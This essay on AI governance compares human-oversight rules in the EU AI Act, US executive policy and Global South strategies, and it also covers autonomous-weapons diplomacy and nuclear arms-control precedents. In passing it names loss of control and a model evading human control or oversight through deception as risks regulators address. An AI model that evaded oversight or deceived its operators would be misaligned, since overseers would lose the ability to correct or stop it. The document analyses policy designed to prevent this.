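The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five abilities that the system's design must give an overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate". Suppose an official oversees software that recommends whether to grant disability benefits. She must be able to understand what the software can and cannot do, and to monitor it closely enough to notice, for example, that refusals doubled last week. She must be able to interpret its output correctly, so that she doesn't read a risk score of 0.7 as a 70 per cent chance of fraud. She must also be able to disregard or reverse any individual result, and to halt the whole system safely with a stop button or something similar, which she would use when every result is suspect.

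The remaining ability is to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laws rarely name a cognitive bias. This one requires providers only to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, and people can know about a bias and still have it.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the causes of automation bias do not match the way the Act divides responsibility. For example, an official may approve every recommendation partly because the provider's software displays it in large green letters, and partly because her manager expects 200 files a day. It would be hard to say whether the provider or her employer had failed. Proving that she was biased would also be hard. If she agrees with the software in 98 cases out of 100, she may be deferring to it, or the software may be right in those 98 cases. A regulator would need to know the correct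 decisions to tell the difference, and in many cases nobody knows them.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. A deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. But this rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to someone losing their freedom. Chinese law also places looser limits on the state than on companies, so this weakness is not unique to one-party government.

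The article gives powers to the official but gives no rights to the person whose benefit she refuses. Those rights come mainly from the EU's 2016 data protection law, which generally lets people refuse significant decisions that a machine makes alone. Where the law allows such decisions, it usually entitles people to ask for a human to intervene and to contest the result.

### When the duties apply

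Companies were originally due to comply with the high-risk rules in August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the type of system. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed delaying these dates. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new schedule covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14.

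| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as software for hiring or benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that are on the market before the rules apply | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists a separate deadline of August 2030 for public authorities. An algorithm like the one behind the Dutch benefits scandal could therefore run until then without meeting Article 14, unless its design changed significantly.

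In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up their supervisory arrangements, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. They insist that they are not lowering the level of protection, but they also softened a related duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding. One delay with stated reasons is weak evidence that the EU has adopted oversight in words only, though a second would be harder to explain in the same way.

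### Loss of control in the code of practice

The AI Act covers highly capable AI in a separate chapter on general-purpose models. The duties in that chapter took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The EU can therefore already act against a company that neglects the risk of losing control of a powerful model, but it cannot yet use Article 14 against an office that lets software refuse benefits without a human checking the decisions.

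The EU AI Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. One of the Act's explanatory recitals repeats the phrase "unintended issues of control" from the Bletchley declaration, a non-binding summit text.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply. Loss of control is one of four risks that its signatories must always examine for such models, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A company first decides how much risk it will accept and how to measure that risk. It then tests the model and, if the risk is too high, must reduce it before going ahead.

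The code comes much closer to a norm in Jurkovich's sense than the summit declarations did, because it names an actor and an act, and a company that releases a model after finding the risk unacceptable clearly violates it. But each company sets its own limit, and signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused but still has to satisfy the Act by other means.

### What survived in Washington

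American rules on stopping AI systems predate the Biden administration. In December 2020, President Trump signed an order on trustworthy AI in federal agencies. According to Harrison's summary, the order called for clear human roles, regular monitoring and ways to deactivate AI systems.

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the standards institute NIST published in January 2023, recommends that organisations define and document how people will oversee a system. It also recommends giving someone the responsibility and means to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose results depart from its intended use. The quoted words also appear in Trump's 2020 order. The framework is voluntary, and each organisation decides which of its systems are high-risk.

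President Biden added binding rules. His October 2023 order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and it named a model's ability to evade human control or oversight through deception as one of the dangers. In March 2024, the White House budget office required agencies using AI that affected people's rights or safety to provide extra human oversight and train operators to resist automation bias. Agencies also had to let people harmed by a decision appeal to a human and, where practicable, let people opt out of the AI system beforehand.

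Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. In April 2025, the budget office replaced its memorandum with one that puts more emphasis on using AI quickly.

| Before January 2025 | Since January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Agencies must provide human oversight of consequential uses | Survived |
| People can appeal to a human | Survived, "when appropriate" |
| People can opt out in favour of a human | Dropped |
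| Agencies must take specific steps against algorithmic discrimination | Dropped |
| Developers must report safety tests of the most powerful models | Dropped |
| "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | Renamed "high-impact" AI |
| US AI Safety Institute | Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation |

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework, but did not ask it to remove the passages on human oversight. The plan also proposed a government research programme on AI control and on understanding how models reach their results, but did not require companies to be able to stop their models. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) found that the White House's National Policy Framework for AI still included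 the idea of keeping a human in the loop.

### Opposition to global rules and opposition to human control

The action plan accuses international bodies, including the UN, the OECD and the G20, of promoting burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct. Trump's speech to Pacific Rim leaders in November 2026 and his diplomats' votes at the UN are consistent with that complaint. These are objections to foreigners making rules for American companies. A government can hold them and still require its own officials to check what a machine decides. Showing hostility to human control itself would require evidence such as an order to agencies to stop reviewing automated decisions, or an official's argument that the software needs no review. The April 2025 memorandum is evidence against such hostility.

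When the administration dropped the reporting duty, it lost a source of information about models that might escape human control, whether or not it meant to weaken that control. Rival governments also cannot hold the United States to its domestic rules.

In June 2026 Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July.

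These powers increase state control of AI. They would also support human control if officials used the 30 days to check whether a company could stop its model. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can hardly judge what officials look for.

### Whether the United States borrowed from Europe

Harrison compared seven EU documents from 2018 to 2021 with eight American ones from 2019 to 2023 and concluded that the American approach had moved towards the European one. American officials increasingly wrote about "trustworthy" AI and sorted systems by risk, as the EU's experts had recommended.

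Harrison then tested four explanations. There was no sign that the EU had coerced the United States. Harrison also rejected learning, in which a government copies a policy because it worked, since it was too early to say whether the European policy had worked. Harrison accepted emulation, in which a government adopts a norm because it seems appropriate, since American documents appealed to rights and values. Harrison also accepted competition, in which a government adopts a norm for economic advantage, since the documents presented public trust as necessary for the AI industry to grow.

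The study shows that the texts became more alike, but its evidence about why is weak. An American official who had never read the European guidelines could have written that AI should respect rights, or that customers buy what they trust. None of the documents confirms that the United States was following the EU. A 2021 NIST draft did cite the European guidelines, but alongside the OECD's principles and Trump's 2020 order. Both sides had endorsed the OECD principles in 2019, so they may both have drawn on those. Harrison acknowledges that documents may not reveal officials' real motives and that the study could have missed other influences.

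The evidence that the United States borrowed from Europe is especially weak for human oversight. It was the first requirement in the European guidelines, but it is not among the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in NIST's framework, which treats it as part of how an organisation manages its systems. The language about deactivating systems in Trump's order probably has a domestic origin, since the Pentagon had adopted a similar principle ten months earlier.

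### Whether EU rules spread through markets

The EU can also influence other countries without persuading them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. A company that has to meet European rules may find it cheaper to sell the same product everywhere. Other governments may then copy the rules, partly because their own companies already follow them.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) predicted that parts of the draft AI Act would spread in both ways. They expected companies to apply the European requirements on risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity more widely. That list omits human oversight, plausibly because a company can export software with an override button but not the training, authority and time an official needs to use it. They also expected less effect on government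 systems and credit scoring, because those markets tend to be regional. Trade will therefore probably do little to spread the norm that a person should review benefit decisions.

They thought China was more likely than the United States to copy European law, but unlikely to adopt protections for individuals against the state's use of AI. Chinese law does follow this pattern, but the forecast was only partly a prediction, since China had already passed its data protection law in 2021.

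There is not much evidence yet of the Act's effects abroad. Companies have little reason to follow Article 14 in other countries before they have to follow it in the EU. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, requires human supervision of "high-impact" AI. This fits the prediction that governments would copy the EU, but it does not show that they did so because of trade.

The code of practice is a better example because a company usually trains one model for the whole world, so tests it runs to satisfy the EU also protect people elsewhere. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published their own safety frameworks before the code existed. The EU may partly have written down what these companies already did, much as diplomats may write military practice into rules on weapons.

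### The localization test for one EU clause and one US clause

For automated decisions about people, the core duty is to have a competent person who supervises the system and can overturn its results. The table compares Article 14's list of abilities with the oversight requirement in the April 2025 memorandum to show what each government did with this shared duty. The comparison does not depend on one government having copied the other.

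| Question | EU: Article 14 | US: April 2025 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| What core duty survives? | Overseers must be able to understand, override and stop a high-risk system | Agencies must provide suitable human oversight and intervention for high-impact AI |
| What did the authors prune? | Systems outside the high-risk list, and the two-person check for some police and border uses | Private companies, and any detailed list of what overseers must be able to do |
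| What did they graft on? | Product safety law, with duties on makers before they sell a system | Faster government use of AI, and waivers that an agency's chief AI officer can grant |
| Does any decision depend on the result? | Not before December 2027 | Yes, if agencies enforce it, because since April 2026 they have had to stop using systems that fail the requirements and have no waiver |

Both texts pass the test for localized versions of the duty. The European clause is much more precise and covers private employers and banks as well as public offices. The American clause already applies, but it does not protect job applicants rejected by a private company's software. Agencies also have wide discretion over what oversight is "suitable", and a new administration can replace a memorandum without asking Congress.

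To show that the American clause affects practice, a researcher would need to find an agency that gave up a useful system because nobody could oversee it properly. It would also help to know how many waivers agencies have granted. If they routinely waived the duty for their most consequential systems, it would have remained in the text after the change of administration but had little effect in practice.

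### The objection that people oversee machines badly

Both clauses depend on people being able to oversee AI effectively. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made by machines alone, while others called for officials to keep their discretion or have a meaningful part in the decision. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for. He also argues that the policies make matters worse by letting a government adopt a flawed system on the grounds that someone is checking it, and letting everyone blame that person when the system fails.

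There is evidence that people trust machines too much. When researchers from the University of Essex observed London police trials of live facial recognition, officers judged 26 of 42 matches credible, but only eight proved correct. People also override machines for bad reasons. After Kentucky gave judges risk scores for defendants awaiting trial, the judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

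Even a fairly good reviewer can do harm. Suppose software decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 50 wrong. An official reviews them all and corrects 30 of the 50 mistakes, but also overturns 4 per cent of the 950 correct decisions, which is 38. There are now 58 mistakes. If the software is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the official corrects a share *c* of its mistakes and spoils a share *f* of its correct decisions, review reduces the number of mistakes only if

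e × c > (1 − e) × f.

With these numbers, review would reduce the total number of mistakes only if the official wrongly changed fewer than about 3.2 per cent of the correct decisions. If better software made mistakes in only 1 per cent of cases, the limit would fall to 0.6 per cent. A reviewer who improves a poor system can therefore make a good one worse. This count treats all mistakes as equal, but a society might accept a few more wrong payments to avoid wrongly refusing someone who cannot work.

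Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reply that the evidence is mixed. People do sometimes catch a machine's errors. When a fault gave staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, some wrong risk scores, they were less likely to follow those scores than the correct ones. Software can also help by referring only uncertain cases to a person. In one such method, the software produces a set of answers that very probably includes the right one, and a person chooses only when the set contains more than one answer.

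Under one proposal, effective oversight has four conditions. The overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly supports the first two. It can do less about the others, such as when an official is too bored to concentrate or cares more about avoiding an argument with a manager than about preventing mistakes.

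Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept that oversight fails easily and can create an illusion of control. They propose to stop relying on the person who checks individual results and to have someone else review results in bulk and get the system redesigned when the results go wrong. A compliance officer would enforce the rules. An official who sees one strange debt notice may think it is an exception, but a colleague who sees that notices have risen tenfold is more likely to suspect the software.

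Much of this reply is consistent with Green's position, since Green also wants institutions to take more responsibility for oversight. Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the task and that people can oversee it as planned, and then to submit its case to public review. The remaining disagreement is about timing, because Article 14 and the American memorandum require oversight and leave organisations to make it effective, while Green wants evidence that it works before anyone relies on it.

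The EU could still move partway towards this position through technical standards, without amending the Act again. These standards, whose lateness caused the delay, will spell out how providers can comply. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* recommends that the standards refer to current research on how people work with AI. A standard could go further and require a provider to plant known errors in a trial and report how many the overseers caught.

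## How governments of the Global South adapt and make norms of human control

Most governments in the Global South buy their AI from American or Chinese companies, and their documents on civilian AI mostly adapt ideas that UNESCO, the OECD or the EU published first. But Latin American, Caribbean and African governments have helped to make a norm of human control over weapons, and an African human rights body has extended it to AI in general.

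### Human oversight in four civilian texts

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) covers the most countries, as the union has 55 member states. UNESCO gave technical help, and the union's Executive Council adopted the strategy in Accra that July. None of its eight guiding principles or fifteen areas for action is specifically about human control. The strategy mentions human control in a summary of an earlier African resolution, but the summary omits the word "meaningful", which the resolution had used to describe the control it asked for.

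The local additions are much more prominent. Under the strategy's "Local First" principle, AI in Africa should address African problems such as food security and health care. The strategy warns that English-language generative AI threatens African languages and that foreign systems may undermine national sovereignty. It also appeals to Ubuntu, an African ethic of shared humanity, which it says respects "collective community over individuality".

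Ubuntu could change the purpose of human oversight. Suppose a bank's software slightly lowers the credit score of everyone from one district. An official who reviews each refusal separately may find nothing wrong, but someone who looks at the district as a whole would notice the pattern. The strategy recommends consulting affected communities for this kind of assessment. A government could also use ubuntu as an excuse to ignore one person's complaint for the good of the group, so it is safer as an addition to individual review than as a replacement.

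The strategy also calls for independent bodies that can enforce standards and provide redress, and for an African ethics board to review plans for large AI systems that could significantly affect African societies. Such a review would come close to a norm about highly capable AI, but a company building its models in California would have little reason to apply for one. Member states have to turn these proposals into national law. Akana and King'ori, in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, expect the strategy to guide them, but its core projects are not due to start until 2028.

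The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a voluntary guide on AI governance in February 2024 and extended it to generative AI a year later. Both texts borrow heavily from frameworks written by Singapore, which had already adapted the norm locally. Under the guide, companies should estimate the likelihood and severity of harm from a system, then choose a level of human involvement. For example, a doctor might approve every diagnosis, while nobody needs to approve a shopping recommendation. EU officials had toured Asian capitals in 2023 to argue for binding rules like their own, Reuters reported. ASEAN instead adopted the idea of human oversight without making it legally binding, much as it had done with common security in the 1990s.

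India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 include human oversight in a principle called "People First". The next principle, "Innovation over Restraint", favours responsible innovation over caution when other things are equal. The guidelines list loss of control as a risk of AI but recommend relying on existing laws for now. They also promote computing power, data in Indian languages and the use of India's public systems for digital identity and payments. In *PM's statement during the BRICS session*, Modi (2025) had already described AI as a tool "to enhance human values and capabilities".

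Brazil's AI bill goes furthest, but it is not binding until Congress agrees on a final text and the president signs it. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, and a special committee of the Chamber of Deputies took it up in 2025. Under the Senate's version, people affected by a high-risk system could demand an explanation, contest its decisions and have a human review them. Violations could bring fines of up to 50 million reais.

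Brazil's 2018 data protection law originally gave people the right to have a natural person review automated decisions about them. Before the law took effect, the government removed the requirement that the reviewer be a natural person, and in 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed an attempt to restore a version of it. A company can therefore arguably use another automated system to review a decision that someone contests.

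| Text | What it says about human control | What the authors grafted on | Enforceable duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Union strategy, 2024 | Repeats an earlier call to keep AI under human control | Development, Ubuntu, African languages, sovereignty | No |
| ASEAN guide, 2024, and expansion, 2025 | Companies should match human involvement to the risk | Flexibility for companies and for member states | No |
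| Indian guidelines, 2025 | Human oversight is part of putting people first | A preference for innovation, Indian languages, public digital systems | No new one |
| Brazilian bill, Senate version | People can have a human review high-risk decisions | Protection for workers, payment for authors whose work trains AI | Yes, if it becomes law |

None of the additions about language, community or local ownership cancels the duty of oversight. The duty is weak in the first three texts because the people who wrote them chose not to legislate, as have many richer governments. The Brazilian text has the firmest duty and most resembles the EU's AI Act. This is weak evidence that copying preserves a norm better than adapting it, because Brazilian legislators had promised human review before the European Commission proposed its Act.

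### An African principle from a weapons campaign

The resolution behind the African Union's summary came from the union's African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. In February 2021 the commission's *Resolution on the need to undertake a Study* (2021) appealed to states to keep all AI with far-reaching consequences for humans under "meaningful human control". It called such control an "emerging norm" that should become a human rights principle.

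The phrase "meaningful human control" began in 2013 in Article 36's campaign on autonomous weapons. The Commission first used it in 2015, in a comment on the right to life that required such control over any machine autonomy in selecting human targets. In 2018 the African states told UN weapons experts that giving up control to machines was "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant, and against public conscience". The 2021 resolution extended the demand to civilian AI, nine months before UNESCO adopted its recommendation. The resolution's preamble mentions policing, border control, elections and commercial decisions.

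This is what Acharya calls grafting, because the Commission attached a foreign phrase to a charter that African states already accepted. But the Commission removed very little from the norm and applied it to far more machines than its inventors had. The resolution is also a clear case of norm subsidiarity, in which weaker states make norms to protect their autonomy or correct their exclusion. In it, the Commission asks for global rules on AI to take account of "freedom from domination of one people by another", and for African states to help write them.

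The result is still incomplete by Jurkovich's test. The resolution names states as the actors but does not explain which consequences are "far reaching" or what makes control meaningful, so a violation would be hard to prove. The resolution is also not binding. The Commission promised a study to develop guidelines, and Biometric Update's *Comments wanted on study detailing rights impact of AI adoption in Africa* reports that experts reworked a draft in 2024 before the Commission opened it to public comment.

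The African Union's strategy may have given human control little space because the union's department for infrastructure and energy led work on it, whereas human rights officials drafted the resolution. Finnemore and Sikkink saw a similar effect among the World Bank's economists. An African government that prefers growth can quote the strategy to critics who quote the resolution.

### Regional declarations on autonomous weapons

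Costa Rica organised the first regional conference on autonomous weapons in Belén in February 2023. In a communiqué, more than thirty Latin American and Caribbean governments called for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty, with both prohibitions and regulations, to preserve meaningful human control over force. That September, the Caribbean Community adopted a declaration at a conference in Trinidad and Tobago. Sierra Leone hosted West African governments in Freetown in April 2024, and they issued a similar communiqué. All three groups of governments called for a treaty, which is more than the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) could agree on in 2026.

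Few of these governments build such weapons, but they have reasons to fear them. *Submission of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights' Focal Point* (Dersso, 2025) notes that a branch of Islamic State in West Africa has deployed armed drones and that jamming of satellite navigation has affected flights in eastern Congo. It also notes that military AI depends on cobalt, lithium and rare earths, which are abundant in Africa, and that fighting over minerals has long contributed to conflict there. Because a rule about human control over targeting would not protect miners, the African Commission wants any regulation of military AI to cover the extraction of its materials too. It bases this position on the African Charter's rights to peace, development and natural resources.

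The conferences also gave a voice to governments that had none in the CCW. More than sixty UN members, including several small Caribbean states, are not parties to that treaty. Every UN member could take part when the General Assembly's disarmament committee first voted on a resolution on autonomous weapons, on 1 November 2023. The resolution's preamble acknowledged the meetings in Costa Rica and in Trinidad and Tobago.

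It is harder to show that the declarations won votes. The resolution received 164 votes, far more than the two conferences could account for, and many participants would probably have supported it anyway. The Freetown meeting took place in April 2024, so it cannot explain West African votes in 2023. The declarations mattered more as preparation, because governments that had already agreed on a regional demand for a treaty could join the growing group for which Brazil spoke in Geneva without first working out a position.

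The declarations fit the part of norm subsidiarity about exclusion, since they come from states with little influence over military technology. They fit the part about autonomy less well, because Asian and African leaders at Bandung in 1955 wanted great powers to leave weaker states alone, whereas a weapons treaty would bind its weaker members too. Richer countries also contributed to the norm. Its central phrase came from a British organisation, and Austria introduced the UN resolution.

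Many of the signatories today sacrifice nothing by promising to give up these weapons, because they do not have them. Cheap drones are making this less true every year, and Brazil, which has its own arms industry, would already be giving something up.

### What BRICS included and left out

In July 2025, the leaders of BRICS issued a statement in Rio de Janeiro on the global governance of AI. The group is named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and has since added members such as Egypt, Ethiopia and Indonesia. The leaders promised a human-centred approach with "ultimate authority and oversight from humans", and said they would prioritise human supervision.

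The leaders used the strong phrase "ultimate authority" in half a sentence of a seven-page document, and did not say who must exercise it or over which decisions. They were much more specific about international politics. They put the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, defended each country's right to make its own rules, and warned against technical standards that keep developing economies out of the market. D'Auria, writing for the summit's Brazilian hosts, presented fair access to AI as a central demand.

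The leaders also limited the statement to non-military uses. Without that limit, they might not have agreed on any statement about human authority, because Brazil was about to become the main advocate of negotiations on autonomous weapons, while Russia and India opposed a treaty.

In a short passage on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a name for AI that matches people across most kinds of work, the leaders called for ethical research and responsible deployment. They warned that AGI "concentrated in the hands of a few actors" could increase inequality and create new forms of dependence. Their concern is closer to control by a company or a foreign state, and they did not mention the possibility that nobody would control AGI.

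For Ethiopia and South Africa, this is norm subsidiarity. China is harder to fit because it has some of the world's leading AI companies and so is hardly excluded from AI. But it is excluded from the best American chips, and a demand for open access serves its interests as well as Ethiopia's.

BRICS leaders addressed AI again in their New Delhi declaration of September 2026. *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (Zhang, 2026) reports that they saw "immense opportunities" in AI for economic growth and sustainable development.

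### Whether safety norms could close off development

Some critics regard AI safety as a rich-country agenda that could keep poorer countries from developing. Part of their complaint is about who wrote the rules. Only three African countries (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) signed the Bletchley declaration. Timcke, in *AI Regulation Paradigms and the Struggle over Control Rights*, counted one African member among the 29 of the Global Partnership on AI. The African Union's strategy gives practical reasons for this low participation, such as the cost of travelling to meetings in rich cities and a lack of information about when they take place.

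Unlike most safety researchers, Timcke defines control in terms of "control rights", the power to decide who shapes AI, for what purposes and for whose benefit. On this view, the Global South has almost no control. A Zambian official might be able to overrule a foreign company's software in every case and still have no say in what the company builds, what data it takes or what it charges. Because "transparent exploitation is still exploitation", transparency and accountability requirements would not change that.

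Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, add that imported rules can do harm even when their content is good. They call it cultural imposition when powerful countries' frameworks are the only ones on offer, and hermeneutical injustice when people's own ways of understanding a harm do not count as knowledge. They observe that even what counts as the worst case depends on culture. Researchers in California may fear a rogue superintelligence most, while someone else may fear a chatbot that teaches children a foreign idea of how women should behave. Their remedy amounts to more shared rules, provided that more people write them. They propose agreement through the United Nations on the main benefits and harms and on a few essential standards, with room for different laws.

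The other part of the complaint is about the shortage of doctors. Suppose a clinic takes 1,000 chest X-rays a month, and 50 of the patients have tuberculosis. Its software flags 200 scans, including 40 of the 50 cases. A visiting doctor has time to read only 200 scans. If the law requires a doctor to read every scan before anyone receives a result, 800 patients have to wait, and the doctor will find about 10 cases in a random 200. If the doctor reads the 200 flagged scans instead, the clinic can find 40. A rule that suits a rich hospital could leave about 30 more people untreated in a poor clinic like this one.

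The example counts against only one form of oversight, because a human still confirms each diagnosis in the better arrangement. ASEAN's advice to match human involvement to the risk would allow that arrangement. The World Health Organization goes further. Since 2021, it has accepted software in place of human readers when screening people aged 15 or older for tuberculosis.

Poorer countries also have their own reasons to want human review of automated decisions. The Indian state of Telangana cancelled about 1.9 million food ration cards between 2014 and 2019, partly using software that judged eligibility, according to a 2024 investigation by the Reporters' Collective and Al Jazeera. After the Supreme Court ordered in-person checks, officials found that at least 7.5 per cent of the first 200,000 or so cancellations they reviewed were wrong, which meant families had lost rations they were entitled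 to.

Few companies in the Global South train models large enough to fall under norms about highly capable AI, so a duty to test such models before release would mainly affect American and Chinese developers. Buyers elsewhere might have to wait longer or pay more, but they have more reason to fear restrictions on access. The Biden administration's "diffusion framework" limited exports of AI technology and put India in a second tier of countries. ThePrint reported that a Trump administration official reminded the Delhi summit of this in February 2026. Governments can require developers to be able to stop their models without also restricting who may buy them, but a poor country has no guarantee that powerful governments will do one without the other.

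### Who has the strongest interest in control

The opposite claim is that countries without the most advanced AI models have the strongest interest in controlling them. These countries would share the harm if a model escaped human control, but would receive less of the profit from taking that risk.

Suppose a company could release a model early without testing whether anyone can stop it. The release would bring the world expected gains worth 100 and expected harm worth 80. The company's home country has 4 per cent of the world's population and receives 60 of the gains, while the harm falls evenly on everyone. The home country can expect a net gain of 56.8 (60 − 3.2), so its government may want the release, but the rest of the world can expect a net loss of 36.8 (40 − 76.8) and should want the test.

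The rest of the world would also benefit from the early release if it received more than 76.8 of the 100 in gains. This helps explain why governments of the Global South rarely separate safety from access. A government that expects to share in the gains has less reason to delay a release, even though sharing them does not make the model safer.

Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome*, argue that some of these governments also have more influence than people assume. Developers may train models in data centres on their territory, or hire their citizens to rate a model's answers, which is a common step in training. Local programmers may modify powerful open models. India already had 18 supercomputers from a national programme when the paper was written. Coalitions of poorer states have changed global rules before, for example by arguing that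 public health matters more than patents on medicines.

But such arguments can work against safety too. Abungu and colleagues note that the claim that moving away from fossil fuels would hold back growth influenced climate negotiations. They ask what would happen if the Global South came to believe that highly capable AI was crucial for its development. BRICS leaders moved toward that view in 2025, when they asked for AGI research to help accelerate growth in developing countries.

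The argument that governments without frontier AI have an interest in preventing loss of control is convincing, but it predicts their behaviour poorly. If they acted on this interest, they would be leading the campaign against loss of control, but they have mostly followed others. They do lead on autonomous weapons, which already injure people in their regions. The African Union's strategy does ask its commission to lead Africa's part in debates on "future planetary and existential risks of AI", which gives African diplomats a mandate they could use.

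### Where the governments disagree

Brazilian senators want to make human review a right, while India's government prefers guidelines. Vietnam has gone beyond ASEAN's voluntary guide with an AI law that took effect in March 2026, but Singapore, another ASEAN member, has relied mainly on voluntary frameworks.

The regional declarations on weapons leave out some disagreement within each region. Mali and Niger voted against the first UN resolution in November 2023, alongside Russia, Belarus and India. The two West African countries had military governments with close ties to Russia, and were leaving the regional bloc when their neighbours met in Freetown. In Southeast Asia, the Philippines campaigns for a treaty, while Singapore also endorsed the American political declaration on military AI, which contains no bans.

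Governments in the same regions split differently over nuclear weapons. Mexico helped propose the 2025 resolution on nuclear command systems, but Argentina and two African states opposed it. India and Pakistan both abstained, although the two rivals have taken opposite sides on autonomous weapons from the start. Pakistan was the first government to call for a ban on those weapons, in 2013.

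## What helps a safety norm survive great-power rivalry

Rivals such as India and Pakistan, or the United States and China, sometimes take the same side on human control of AI and sometimes take opposite sides. Rivalry alone therefore does not determine whether a norm will hold between two governments, but research on arms control and on norms suggests six conditions that might.

### Six proposed conditions

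Each condition rests on an argument about how competing governments behave:

1. The danger is shared. An accident in one country would also harm its rival, and the rival cannot protect itself alone. Each government therefore gains when the other takes precautions.
2. Compliance costs little relative advantage. Rivals care how they are doing compared with each other, so a government may refuse a rule that would make it safer if the rule would also let its rival get ahead. A norm that hardly slows either side avoids this problem.
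3. Others can see a breach. Governments obey partly to avoid blame and retaliation, and nobody can blame a government for an act that nobody has detected. A norm is therefore safer if breaches leave evidence of who committed them.
4. Experts on both sides talk to each other and have access to their leaders. Few leaders can judge a technical danger themselves, and they distrust what a rival's officials tell them about it. Experts can compare evidence and bring a common view home, but this helps only if their leaders listen.
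5. The norm belongs to neither rival. A government that accepts its rival's rule may look weak and strengthens the rival's claim to lead. It can accept the same rule more easily from a third party.
6. The wording lets each side accept the norm for its own reasons. Governments with different political beliefs seldom agree on why something matters, but a norm only requires them to agree on what to do.

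The first three conditions are about costs and benefits, and a simple inequality shows how they interact. A government that thought only about its interests would keep to a norm as long as

G < D + p × L,

where G is the advantage over its rival that it would gain by cheating, D is the damage that cheating would do to its own country, p is the chance that others find out, and L is what it would lose if they did. If G is 10, D is 2 and L is 40, the government complies only if it expects others to detect more than one breach in five. If G is 1, it complies even if nobody is watching. Nobody can measure these quantities for a real government, but the inequality suggests that a norm needs visible breaches only when cheating pays.

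### Nuclear locks and naval manners

In the early 1960s the United States developed permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised people from setting off a nuclear weapon. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, President Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies in Europe until there were plans to fit locks to them. Officials were at first worried about their own side, fearing that an ally might seize a weapon or that someone might make "a psychotic attempt to fire one".

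The United States then shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) says this was possible because both governments saw that they would benefit from preventing an accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon secrets. American officials could not check whether the Soviet Union installed any. But Soviet leaders had little to gain by leaving the locks out, since the locks would protect them from disobedient officers without stopping them from launching their own weapons.

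Sharing became harder as the technology became more complicated. Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, compared this case with later ones, including American failures to cooperate with China. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Ding argues that complex safety technologies require close technical cooperation and considerable trust, because each side risks exposing something sensitive. Methods for keeping AI under control are probably more like the complicated locks, since explaining how to stop a model from evading its operators may mean explaining how to train it. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) therefore suggests that discussing risk management and incident reporting may be safer than discussing technical matters.

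The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 required more of both sides. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other for years. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with two Soviet ships in two days, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. Under the agreement, ships had to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions and avoid simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side.

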